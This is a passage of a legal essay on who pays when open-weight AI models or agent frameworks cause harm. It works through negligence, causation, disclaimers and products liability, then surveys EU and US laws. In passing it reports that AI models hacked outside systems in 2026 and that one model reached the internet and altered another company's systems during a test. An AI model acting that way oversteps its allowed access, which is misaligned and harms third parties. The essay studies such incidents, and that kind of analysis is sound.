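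The baker's best precedent is *United States v. Stevens* (2008). Robert Stevens died in the 2001 anthrax attacks, and his widow sued the federal government, alleging that the anthrax came from a poorly secured army laboratory. Florida's supreme court held that a laboratory with such material has a duty to guard against theft and criminal use. A duty to secure anthrax implies a duty not to give it away freely, so a company that publishes a comparably dangerous model would struggle to argue that it has no duty at all. However, unlike anthrax, Heron has lawful uses for millions of people. A court would probably find a duty more readily if Heron could carry out an attack by itself than if it only explained how firewalls work.

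### Was the release careless?

In 1947, Learned Hand, the judge who threw out the sugar sellers' convictions in *Falcone*, also wrote the best-known test for carelessness. Roughly, it is careless to skip a precaution if the burden of taking it would have been smaller than the harm it could be expected to prevent.

To illustrate the test with invented numbers, suppose an attack would do $1 billion in damage, and a $2 million precaution cuts the chance of it by 0.5 percentage points. The precaution saves $5 million on average, so skipping it is careless. If it cuts the chance by only 0.1 points, it saves $1 million on average, and a reasonable company could skip it. Nobody can measure the risk of a cyberattack that finely, so each side would hire experts to argue over a fraction of a percentage point. Juries don't usually do this calculation. In California, judges tell them to decide what a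 reasonably careful person would have done.

The cost of a precaution includes any loss to lawful users. Removing virology from a model's training data might make it less useful to criminals, but also to people developing vaccines. If that loss came to $4 million, the $2 million precaution would cost $6 million in total, and even the larger reduction in risk would not justify it. The jury could also consider the benefits of publishing the weights, which let independent researchers study the model and reduce the power of a few large companies.

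Heron's developer can't monitor or recall downloaded copies, so the baker has to identify something the developer should have done before release. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, removed cyberattack material from the training of its open-weight model. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. This is good evidence that the precaution is feasible, and a competitor that skipped it would have to explain why. Answering that most of the industry skipped it too would not be enough. In 1932 Hand held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying radios, although few tugs had them.

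But Kimi's predecessor had scored 33% on the same test, so the new model was much better at hacking than the old one even after the removal. A jury might reasonably wonder whether a developer in that position should release the weights at all.

In principle, releasing a product can be careless even if the maker took every available precaution. Pennsylvania's supreme court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid wrote that if a ground is too dangerous for cricket, "it should not be played there at all", though the woman lost because batsmen very rarely hit balls out of the ground. Judges are more cautious about this kind of claim than about claims that a safeguard was missing. The baker would also have to answer the argument that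 hackers could already download something just as good.

Thorough tests are evidence that a developer took care, but they also produce a record of what it knew. A developer that knew of a serious danger and ignored it may have to pay punitive damages as well as compensation. Ramakrishnan worries that the prospect of lawsuits therefore discourages developers from looking for problems. This is particularly bad for open weights, because finding a problem after release is too late. Tests can also miss a lot, since people often discover how to get more out of a model only after its release.

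### Would the attack have happened anyway?

The baker has to prove that the attacker used Heron and that the attack would not have happened if the developer had taken proper care. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of an attack on the waterworks was 4% without the release and 6% with it. Four of every six attacks would then have happened anyway, so the chance that this one was due to Heron is one in three, which falls short of "more likely than not". The baker could meet that standard on statistics alone only if the release had more than doubled the risk, to above 8%.

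The baker's case is even harder if it rests on a missing precaution rather than on the release itself. When Moonshot removed cyberattack material, Kimi's test score fell by 9.5 points out of 90.5. If real attacks resembled the test, the same precaution would have stopped only about one in ten of the attacks that Heron could otherwise have carried out. Tests like this are a poor guide to real attacks, but the developer's lawyers would certainly cite the figure.

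Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants strict liability for AI developers, thinks that this part of negligence law will defeat many deserving claims. Even if a victim shows that a developer should have done more testing, it may be impossible to show what the tests would have found, or what the developer would have done about it. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the burden of proof when it would shut out a whole class of victims with good claims:

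- When a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, many courts presume that the customer would have followed the warning.
- In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not turn back for a sailor whom nobody had seen for more than five hours. No one could show that a search would have saved him, but the court awarded full damages.
- In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi wrote that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the carelessness caused it.

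Courts tend to be more generous to victims when the carelessness is obvious. If the baker finds an email in which an executive cancels the hacking tests to meet a launch date, the email will help prove carelessness and may also persuade the judge to let the jury decide causation.

I think Ramakrishnan is right that the burden is more flexible than Weil suggests, but the baker needs more flexibility than most of these plaintiffs did. Nobody doubted which ship the sailor had fallen from, whereas the attacker might have used any of a dozen models. The California Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Women whose mothers had taken DES, a drug prescribed during pregnancy, couldn't tell which company had made the pills, so the court let them recover from manufacturers in proportion to each one's market share. But those companies had all made essentially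 the same drug. Open models differ in what they can do, and some developers may have been careful, so a court would probably not apply the same rule to them.

Awarding one third of the damages would fit the 4%-to-6% example better than awarding all or none of them. Some states do something like this for patients who lose a chance of recovery because of a doctor's mistake, but courts have mostly limited the idea to medical cases.

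### The missing usage logs

If the developer had offered Heron only through its own servers, its logs might contain the attacker's requests, but it has no such record when the attacker runs a downloaded copy. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a perverse incentive, because the riskier way to release a model also makes it harder for victims to prove what happened.

He argues that negligence law partly corrects this incentive, since a jury can decide that a developer was careless to choose the riskier kind of release without a good reason. Under strict liability, the developer's carelessness would not matter. But negligence law corrects the incentive only if victims can prove causation, and without logs they may never be able to. So the perverse incentive is probably stronger than his argument suggests.

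Another causation case, *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), might help the baker. A father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard and no sign warning of that, though the law required one or the other. Nobody saw how it happened. California's supreme court made the motel prove that its carelessness had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. The baker could argue that Heron's developer likewise removed the best evidence by publishing the weights. The comparison is imperfect because the motel had broken a safety law, while publishing weights without keeping logs is not generally illegal.

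Evidence can also come from the attacker's own computer. In the Wisconsin case about AI-generated images, prosecutors could name Stable Diffusion as the model the man had used. But this only helps if the police catch the attacker, and a hacker who attacks a waterworks from abroad may never be caught.

### Does the hacker's crime excuse the developer?

The developer next argues that the hacker caused the flood. Under the *Restatement*, however, a crime does not excuse someone whose conduct was careless because it risked that crime. The baker's whole complaint is that Heron could help hackers, so a hacking attack is exactly the danger the developer should have guarded against.

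A large AI developer would have trouble arguing that such an attack was unforeseeable. In 2023 leading companies promised the White House that they would test their models for misuse. If Heron's usage policy forbids hacking, that is further evidence that the developer expected some people to try.

Victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing sued ICI Explosives, alleging that the bombers had used its ammonium nitrate. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit rejected the negligence claim because ICI could not have foreseen that someone would use its fertilizer to blow up the building. That reasoning would protect a developer from liability for a misuse of its model that it could not have foreseen. It would help less with hacking or fraud, because developers openly discuss those misuses in their safety reports.

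### What a licence disclaimer can do

Heron's licence disclaims liability. Bryan Choi observes in *Tainted Source Code* (2025) that essentially all software licences do. Courts have generally enforced such terms, especially when the harm is financial rather than physical.

But the baker never agreed to the licence, and two people can't waive a third person's right to sue. Otherwise a driver could avoid liability to pedestrians by getting the passengers to sign a waiver.

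The disclaimer is more useful against businesses that use the model. If an accounting firm builds a tool on Heron and the tool makes expensive mistakes, the licence may prevent the firm from recovering its losses from the developer. A licence could also require users to compensate the developer for any claims they cause, but the developer can't enforce that requirement against an anonymous criminal.

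### Why products liability may not cover a free download

Products liability might let the baker sue without proving carelessness, but it may not cover a published model, because it applies only to products that someone sells or distributes commercially.

The leading decision on whether a chatbot is a product is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot on the Character.AI app. Before any trial, a federal judge in Florida allowed her products liability claims to go ahead, holding that the app was a product where her claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas it expressed. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle this case and four related ones, so an appeals court is unlikely to review the ruling. Other courts have disagreed about similar software. A Missouri appeals court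 treated Lyft's app as a product in 2025, while a California trial judge decided in 2023 that social-media platforms were not products.

Even if weights are a product, giving them away may not count as commercial distribution. Under the *Restatement*, a company that gives a product away to promote another business is still distributing it commercially. A firm that publishes a model to attract paying customers to its cloud computing service might therefore count as a commercial distributor. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer with no such motive almost certainly would not. Similarly, a 2024 EU directive treats software as a product but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

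American courts could extend products liability to every free release. But products liability applies to everyone in the chain of distribution, so a hobbyist who built a small free app on a defective model could be liable alongside the laboratory that trained it.

The baker would also have to show that Heron was defective. Some states ask whether a product was less safe than its consumers would expect, which is an odd test when the victim is a bystander. The Oklahoma City victims lost their products liability claim because the fertilizer was as safe as a farmer would expect. Heron would presumably meet a hacker's expectations too. The other main test weighs a design's risks against its benefits. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* explains that the 1998 *Restatement* moved the law on design defects toward this test, and so closer to negligence. California's version helps plaintiffs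 because once they show that the design contributed to their injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

### Should developers pay even if they were careful?

Weil would solve many of these problems by making developers strictly liable for certain harms, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. In *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms* (2026), which Ramakrishnan quotes, he argues that under negligence law developers are liable only if they failed to take a precaution. If a model does something dangerous that current science can't predict or prevent, a court can't name a precaution the developer should have taken. The developer then avoids liability, even though the activity was dangerous however carefully it was done.

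Ramakrishnan answers that it can be careless to go ahead despite a large risk that nobody knows how to reduce. He found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by saying its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. When the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI over their son's suicide, for example, the company said it had tested its model thoroughly. I find Ramakrishnan's argument convincing for a chatbot that encourages a child to harm himself. It is less convincing for a general-purpose model that a criminal misuses, because judges sometimes refuse to let juries decide that a company should not have sold a lawful product at all.

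The existing rule on abnormally dangerous activities probably won't help Weil much. It rarely applies to suppliers and, according to the latest *Restatement*, excludes activities in common use. As more laboratories publish models that can hack, publishing one becomes less unusual, even if it is no safer. A legislature could remove these obstacles, but it would have to define the dangerous capabilities, which is hard because finding software flaws takes the same skill whether someone wants to repair or exploit them.

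A stronger objection to strict liability is that it might stop developers from publishing open models that do more good than harm. A developer that gives weights away collects only a small part of their value, while researchers and small businesses get most of the rest, but strict liability would make the developer pay for all the harm. Weil answers that governments should subsidize developers for the benefits others receive. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change decisions about particular capabilities. Even a heavily subsidized developer would have reason to remove a feature that is very useful to most people if it had to pay whenever a criminal misused it.

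He also argues that negligence gives better incentives when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. One of his examples is a company with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of damage:

| Safety measures | Cost | Remaining chance of disaster | Company's own expected loss if liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million |
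| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million |

The last column follows from his figures because the company can't lose more than the $5 billion it has. Under strict liability, moving from basic to advanced measures would cost the company another $40 million and save it only $25 million. It therefore has no financial reason to make the move, even though doing so would save society $1 billion on average. Under negligence, if courts regard the advanced measures as reasonable care, the same $40 million spares the company an expected loss of $50 million.

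Ramakrishnan says that negligence liability gives the company a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive measures too, but on these figures the company would rather risk losing $50 million than spend an extra $190 million to move from basic to comprehensive measures. He accepts that liability alone is inadequate and wants regulators to oversee safety before a release.

### Should open models be exempt?

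A simpler argument from supporters of open source is that people who give something valuable to the public should not have to pay when it goes wrong. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (2026), Choi compares this to charitable immunity, an old doctrine that protected charities, including hospitals, from lawsuits by people they had carelessly injured. Most American states have since abandoned it, wholly or partly. A patient injured by a careless nurse suffers the same harm whether or not the hospital makes a profit.

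Choi's earlier article looks at donated food and blood. Lawmakers wanted to encourage donations, but they generally left donors liable for negligence or gross negligence (extreme carelessness) instead of giving them complete immunity. Choi proposes a similar compromise for donated code, with an exception for academic publication, and says the same principles extend to open-weight models. Under his proposal, the baker would have to show professional negligence or gross negligence, which might make it harder to win than under the ordinary rule.

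That concession makes sense for volunteers. Choi describes how attackers spent years winning the trust of the lone, unpaid maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression program on hundreds of millions of computers, before hiding a back door in it in 2024. It would be harsh to hold him to the standard of a large software company. A company like Meta or Moonshot, which can afford lawyers and safety staff, has a much weaker claim to the same leniency. The comparison with food is also limited, because bad food makes people ill without a criminal's involvement, whereas a claim over a misused model has to account for the criminal who misused it. Choi's argument is a good reason not to exempt open models from negligence law, but it does not show that any particular release was careless.

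Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, reaches a similar conclusion after working as a lawyer at Ai2, a nonprofit laboratory that publishes open models. He is mainly concerned with copyright, privacy and broken licence terms. He argues that sharing the results does not make a developer's unlawful act lawful, and that there is little evidence that open models benefit society more than closed ones. He would protect only genuine non-commercial research that meets strict conditions. Any broader exemption would also have to define "open", a difficult task because developers may publish the weights but withhold the training data or restrict commercial use. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Untangling AI Openness*, prefer the term "open spectrum AI" for this reason.

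AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* warns that proposed reforms, including wider liability for misuse, would discourage developers from publishing their most capable models. The concern is fair, since even a developer that wins in court has to pay for its defense, and a small laboratory may not be able to afford one. But it supports clear rules and early dismissal of weak claims better than it supports a complete exemption. An exemption would leave the baker to pay for the flood even if the developer had been reckless.

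## What have legislatures decided about open releases?

So far, neither the EU nor any American legislature has fully exempted open models from liability or made their developers pay for everything other people do with them. Most of the laws require large developers to take certain steps before a release and leave compensation to the ordinary courts. The main exception is the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

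| Law | Does it cover open weights? | What must the developer do before release? | Who answers for modified versions? | Can a victim sue under it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Yes, with lighter duties for most open models | Adopt a copyright policy and summarize the training data. The most powerful models also need risk testing. | The modifier, for its own changes, but only after very heavy retraining | No |
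| EU Product Liability Directive (products after 9 December 2026) | Only if someone supplies them commercially | Nothing specific | Anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it commercially | Yes, for injury and for damage to private property or data |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Yes, for the largest models | Test the model, add safeguards, and hold it back if the risk was unreasonable | The original developer, unless the retraining was very heavy | No |
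| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Yes, for the largest models | Publish a report on the model and, for big companies, a safety framework | Mostly not addressed | No |
| New York RAISE Act, S 6953-B (from January 2027) | Yes, for the largest models | Much the same as SB 53 | Mostly not addressed | No |
| Federal AI LEAD Act, S. 2937 (not passed) | Yes | Nothing specific, but a defective design or missing warning creates liability | The modifier, and the original developer too if it contributed to the harm | Yes |

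### The EU's partial exemption

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the European market is the model's provider. Since August 2025, providers have had to keep technical documentation for regulators, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open models don't have to keep the documentation or inform businesses, which can examine the downloaded weights themselves. These providers still need the copyright policy and the summary, because weights reveal very little about the training data.

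To qualify as open, a model needs a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. The provider must also publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, but can keep the training data secret. Guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025 exclude licences that ban commercial use or require very large users to get separate permission. Z.AI's licence for GLM-5.3 requires very large hosting companies to pass a security review, so the model could lose its exemption even though the condition seems meant for safety.

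An open model also loses the exemption if it poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can add others. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at about 4 × 10²⁵, is well above the threshold. DeepSeek's V3, released a few months later, is below it, at about 3 × 10²⁴ on the usual estimate, but did at least as well on many tests.

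The provider of a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission, test the model (partly by attacking it), reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. If the provider plans to publish the weights, it must do nearly all of the useful work before release. Protecting the weights from theft no longer matters once anyone can download them.

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who alters a model becomes the provider of the altered version only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Suppose Heron, the imaginary open model from earlier sections, took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train. A company that uses another 1.2 × 10²⁵ to adapt it for chemistry takes on a provider's duties for its changes. The seller who retrained Heron on scam emails might use 10²⁰, one part in 300,000 of the original, and takes on none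 of those duties. Removing safeguards takes little computing power, so a test based on computing power will miss most of the modifications that people worry about.

The AI Act gives victims no claim for damages, though they can complain to a regulator. In 2025 the Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive, a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue under national negligence law. That November it proposed amendments to the Act that would have left the exemption for open models unchanged. They mainly concerned other matters, such as delaying the rules for high-risk uses like hiring.

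### Free software inside a paid product

The Product Liability Directive lets victims sue without having to prove that the manufacturer was careless. It replaces a 1985 directive that did not clearly cover software. The new directive counts software as a product, but excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law.

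Suppose a university group gives away a model that predicts how much heat a house needs. A boiler company builds it into the controllers of the boilers it sells. An error in the model makes one boiler overheat, and a family's house burns down.

The family can sue the boiler company, because it put the finished boiler on the market and a manufacturer is responsible for the components it builds in, including free ones. The university group never put a product on the market, so under the directive the family can't sue it and the boiler company can't recover the money from it. This seems sensible, since the boiler company earns money from the software and can test it before selling anything. If the group had sold the model commercially, the group and the company would each have been liable to the family for the full loss.

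Software can be commercial even if it is free of charge. Under the directive's preamble, supplying software in exchange for a price is a commercial activity, and so is supplying it in exchange for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. It is less clear whether a company is acting commercially when it gives away weights to attract customers to its paid cloud service, and courts will have to decide.

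The directive will rarely help victims of deliberate misuse. It covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), and damage to private property and data. The pensioner who lost her savings to scam emails suffered none of these. The baker whose shop flooded after the attack on the waterworks could not recover for the bakery either, because the directive excludes property used only for business.

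A family whose home flooded in the same attack could claim compensation, but would have to show that Heron was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. It would probably be easier to show that the insecure software running the pump was defective. If it was, the hacker's crime would not reduce the software maker's liability to the family.

### California and New York

California's legislature passed SB 1047, the best-known American bill on altered versions of AI models, in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test for "critical harms", such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that does at least $500 million of damage, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing such a harm. They would also have had to consider "derivatives", meaning copies and altered versions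 made by others. Someone who retrained a model would have taken over as its developer only if the retraining cost more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, written for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) argue that the bill discriminated against open developers. It would have required reasonable care to ensure that people could trace a model's actions back to it. They quote Ben Brooks, then head of public policy at Stability AI, who compared this requirement to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write.

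The complaint about tracing is fair. But the final bill would have required developers to prevent tampering with, and be able to shut down, only the copies they controlled, so nobody would have had to recall a download. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it selected models by size and cost without considering how people used them.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which relies on disclosure. Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report when releasing a new one. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people. The law covers open weights because it defines deploying a model as making it available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". It also requires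 large developers to explain how they secure their "unreleased" weights, so the legislature evidently expected companies to release some.

SB 53 doesn't forbid a dangerous release, and it doesn't hold the original developer responsible for what others do to the weights. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Victims can't sue under the law, but a company's failure to follow its own published framework could be useful evidence in a negligence suit.

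New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after lawmakers agreed to amend it to be close to SB 53. Ramaswamy and Perault complain that early drafts covered models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York, which could include a developer anywhere in the world whose weights somebody ran there. Such broad reach would be a serious problem for a hobbyist, but it matters less in a law that applies only to the biggest developers.

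A bigger weakness of both laws is the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 would not have reached it, so a very capable open model could fall outside both laws.

Other state laws help some victims a little more. Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't defend themselves by saying that the AI acted autonomously. They keep their other defenses, so Heron's developer could still blame the hacker.

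Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 lets people sue anyone who makes available a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a person's voice or likeness without permission. The act could cover a free model trained to imitate one singer, but probably not a general voice model. Its test resembles the one in the federal wiretap-device statute, but under the Tennessee law the person harmed can sue.

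Legislators in other states have tried to go further. AI Frontiers lists California, New York, Rhode Island, Massachusetts and Vermont as states that sought to codify or expand frontier developers' liability when others misuse or modify their models. A 2025 Rhode Island bill (S 358) would have made developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who had never used the model, but it did not become law that year.

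### The AI LEAD Act

The bill in Congress with the most detailed liability rules is S. 2937, introduced in September 2025, which Durbin and Hawley summarize in *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. It would let individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue AI developers in federal court over defective designs, missing warnings and broken promises about a product. Its definition of an AI system is broad enough to include a simple program that recommends films. The summary lists no exception for open models, free software or small developers.

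A business that uses someone else's model would count as a developer if it substantially modified the model or intentionally misused it. The original developer could be liable alongside it if both contributed to the harm. The business would also be liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts. For example, a Boston company that built a chatbot on a Chinese open model could have to pay for a defect that the Chinese laboratory created. Foreign developers would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive court papers before making a system available there. That requirement would be hard to enforce against a laboratory that only posts a file on a public website.

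Two other provisions would be awkward for open developers. One makes contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit liability for harm from an AI system, so the usual open-source disclaimer might not be enforceable. The other applies the bill to any suit filed after it becomes law, even if the harm and the conduct came earlier. That would be hard on a developer that published weights in 2024 and can't recall them.

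Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse in early January 2027 unless it does. The sponsors could then introduce it again.

### Liability for models that act on their own

In 2026 AI companies disclosed that their models had hacked into outside systems, including government websites, and Congress began to consider harm that no user intended. On 29 September Hawley announced plans for a bill to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), the bill would also make clear that criminal hacking penalties apply to AI companies and to people who use an agent to commit crimes.

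Senator Chris Murphy joined Hawley two days later. The bill's formal status and number are unclear. Murphy's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, says the senators "announced" the legislation, while Edward Graham's news report *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026) describes it as introduced.

Recklessness usually means ignoring a known, serious risk, so it is harder to prove than negligence. Still, a developer that saw alarming test results and published the weights anyway might well be reckless. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators that hacking laws may be hard to apply because they require intent, a standard written for human perpetrators. He encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

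Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers over harm that the developers' agents cause (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would similarly hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Such a rule could help someone hurt by a model that broke into a computer on its own, but probably not the baker, because Heron did what the human hacker using it intended.

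### Federal checks before release

The SAFE draft would also have government evaluators test models before deployment and let the commerce secretary block a release that looked unacceptably dangerous. The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before the release of an advanced model. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent organizations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards.

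A power to block releases is more useful for open weights than for a model on the developer's own servers, which a government can order offline later. The Office of Representative Lieu has publicized a House "kill switch" bill that would make companies report certain incidents and preserve records, including telemetry (data that a running system sends back to its maker). A bill like this would effectively ban open releases if it required developers to keep control of downloaded copies too. SB 1047 avoided that problem by limiting its shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control.

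The Trump administration's voluntary safety review apparently excluded open-weight models, as MacCarthy (2026) notes in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Little about the program was public when he wrote in August. He attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new trade group for smaller technology companies.

### Could Congress override the states?

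In June 2026 Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte proposed a three-year ban on state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Such a ban would threaten SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It might not affect an ordinary negligence suit, since negligence law applies to everyone, but a developer would surely argue that a jury's verdict on its training methods amounts to a state law targeting model development.

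Senate negotiators discussed a different trade-off in September. Their draft would override state AI laws but impose a federal duty of care on developers and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). In a letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups urged senators not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards.

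As of early December, none of the SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. The AI LEAD Act would displace state law only where the two conflict, and states could still give more protection. President Trump has issued an executive order against state AI regulation, but an order cannot repeal a state's law by itself, so SB 53 remains in force.

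### The argument over exemptions

Ramaswamy and Perault want lawmakers to punish harmful uses and leave open development alone. One organization may train a model, another may run it, and a third may build it into a product. They argue that the company bringing the product to customers will usually be responsible for any harm, and that open developers "should not be held liable for downstream misuse". They also warn against "bans in disguise", such as a duty to revoke a licence, which open developers couldn't meet because open licences are irrevocable. They worry that rules against American releases would help China set the standard, because by their figures 80% of developers who build with open tools already use Chinese ones.

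Their firm invests in startups, which benefit from free models, but their argument about products is good. It resembles the EU's reasoning about the boiler. The argument is weaker when a criminal runs the downloaded weights at home, because then no company has brought a product to market.

AI Frontiers makes a more limited case. It warns of a "regulatory cliff" at thresholds like 10²⁵ operations, where an open developer suddenly faces uncertain liability for copies it can't control. It would permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only on strong evidence of a risk that no cheaper measure could reduce. But it accepts that governments could, if necessary, require outside evaluations before release and a documented decision to go ahead.

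MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open models too, but sees no reason to exempt them from safety duties. A model can be dangerous whether or not its developer publishes the weights. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version. MacCarthy thinks it would make no sense to test that version less rigorously, and his argument is hard to rebut.

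He is less convincing about safeguards. He answers the objection that users can strip them from an open model by saying that people can also get around them in closed models. That is true, but the company running a closed model can still close a user's account. A better reply is that evaluators should disregard an open model's safeguards when they test it, as Z.AI's own framework advises.

MacCarthy would ban models that fail their tests. Critics object that copies spread around the world in minutes, so only law-abiding Americans would obey. He answers that most people get weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on rented cloud computers, and an American ban can reach both. Such a ban would probably keep a model away from ordinary businesses and many casual criminals. It would do much less to stop a capable group abroad with its own computers, which is why he wants China to cooperate.

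AI Frontiers and MacCarthy agree more about testing before release than the titles of their articles suggest. They disagree more about how much evidence should be enough to stop a release. Neither explains who should compensate the victim if a stranger misuses a model that passed its tests.

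## Who answers for what an open agent framework does?

An AI agent can harm someone even if nobody tries to misuse it, because it may pursue a user's goal in a harmful way the user never considered. Different people often supply the model, the software around it and the add-ons, so the victim may have several possible defendants.

An agent framework is software that connects a model to tools, memory and accounts so it can carry out tasks. A well-known example is OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released as open source in November 2025. It runs on the user's computer, takes instructions through ordinary chat apps, and can read files, send emails and run commands.

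### Who controls what

| Party | What it decides | What it can still do later |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, safety tests, and whether to publish the weights | Monitor and cut off customers of its hosted service, but not people running downloaded weights |
| Framework author | Which tools the model can use, the default permissions, and when a person must approve an action | Ship fixes and warnings, though users may not install them |
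| Add-on publisher | What the add-on does and what access it asks for | Update or withdraw it |
| Registry or other host | Who can publish add-ons and what checks they must pass | Remove an add-on or ban its publisher |
| Deployer (the person or company running the agent) | The task, the model, the accounts and the final permissions | Watch the agent and stop it |
| Victim | Usually only the security of their own systems | Sometimes block the agent |

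An agent framework runs a model in a loop. It sends the model the user's goal and a list of available tools, and the model proposes an action, such as deleting a folder. The framework carries out the action, or asks the user first, and sends the result back to the model, which proposes the next step. The model can't delete anything by itself. The framework's author sets the defaults for which actions run without asking the user and how much of the computer they can reach, but the deployer can usually change them.

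It is easier to show that an agent framework is badly designed than that a set of model weights is. A victim can point to one default setting in the framework and a simple alternative, such as asking the user before deleting anything, but no one can identify which of a model's billions of weights made it behave dangerously.

Framework developers also tend to keep more control over what they release than developers of open models do. Many keep shipping updates, so they can fix a dangerous default after the first accident. Some run a registry of add-ons. In February 2026, Koi Security checked 2,857 add-ons on ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry, and found 341 malicious ones, many of which tricked users into installing password-stealing software. The project then began scanning add-ons for malware, which nobody could do for altered copies of a model on strangers' laptops.

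Keeping the power to change a framework doesn't make its author responsible for every accident, but a jury can easily understand a complaint that the author knew about a dangerous default and left it in place for months. Roman Storm's prosecutors likewise relied on the parts of Tornado Cash that he kept maintaining. If someone copies an open framework and deletes its approval step, the original author has no more control over that copy than a developer has over downloaded model weights.

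### Why the deployer is usually the first defendant

The deployer chose the task, gave the agent its accounts and could have stopped it. A victim can sue the deployer for its own negligence without proving that the deployer helped anyone else do wrong.

The neutral-tool argument is a defense against responsibility for another person's wrong, but when an agent acts unexpectedly, there may be no other wrongdoer. A program can't commit a crime or a tort, because the law doesn't treat it as a person. If no human intended a break-in, the framework's author probably can't have aided and abetted one. The victim then has to show that the author was careless or supplied a defective product, and neutrality is a much weaker defense against those claims.

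American agency law has generally regarded programs as instruments rather than employees. A careful deployer may therefore not be liable at all for harm an agent causes, even though an employer would be vicariously liable for a careless employee.

Contract law is stricter. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. Its drafters called such a program a tool and said the person using it is responsible for the results. If a shop's purchasing agent orders 500 chairs instead of 50, the shop may have to pay for them, though it can argue that the seller should have noticed the mistake. The act concerns transactions, so it doesn't help a stranger whose computer an agent damaged.

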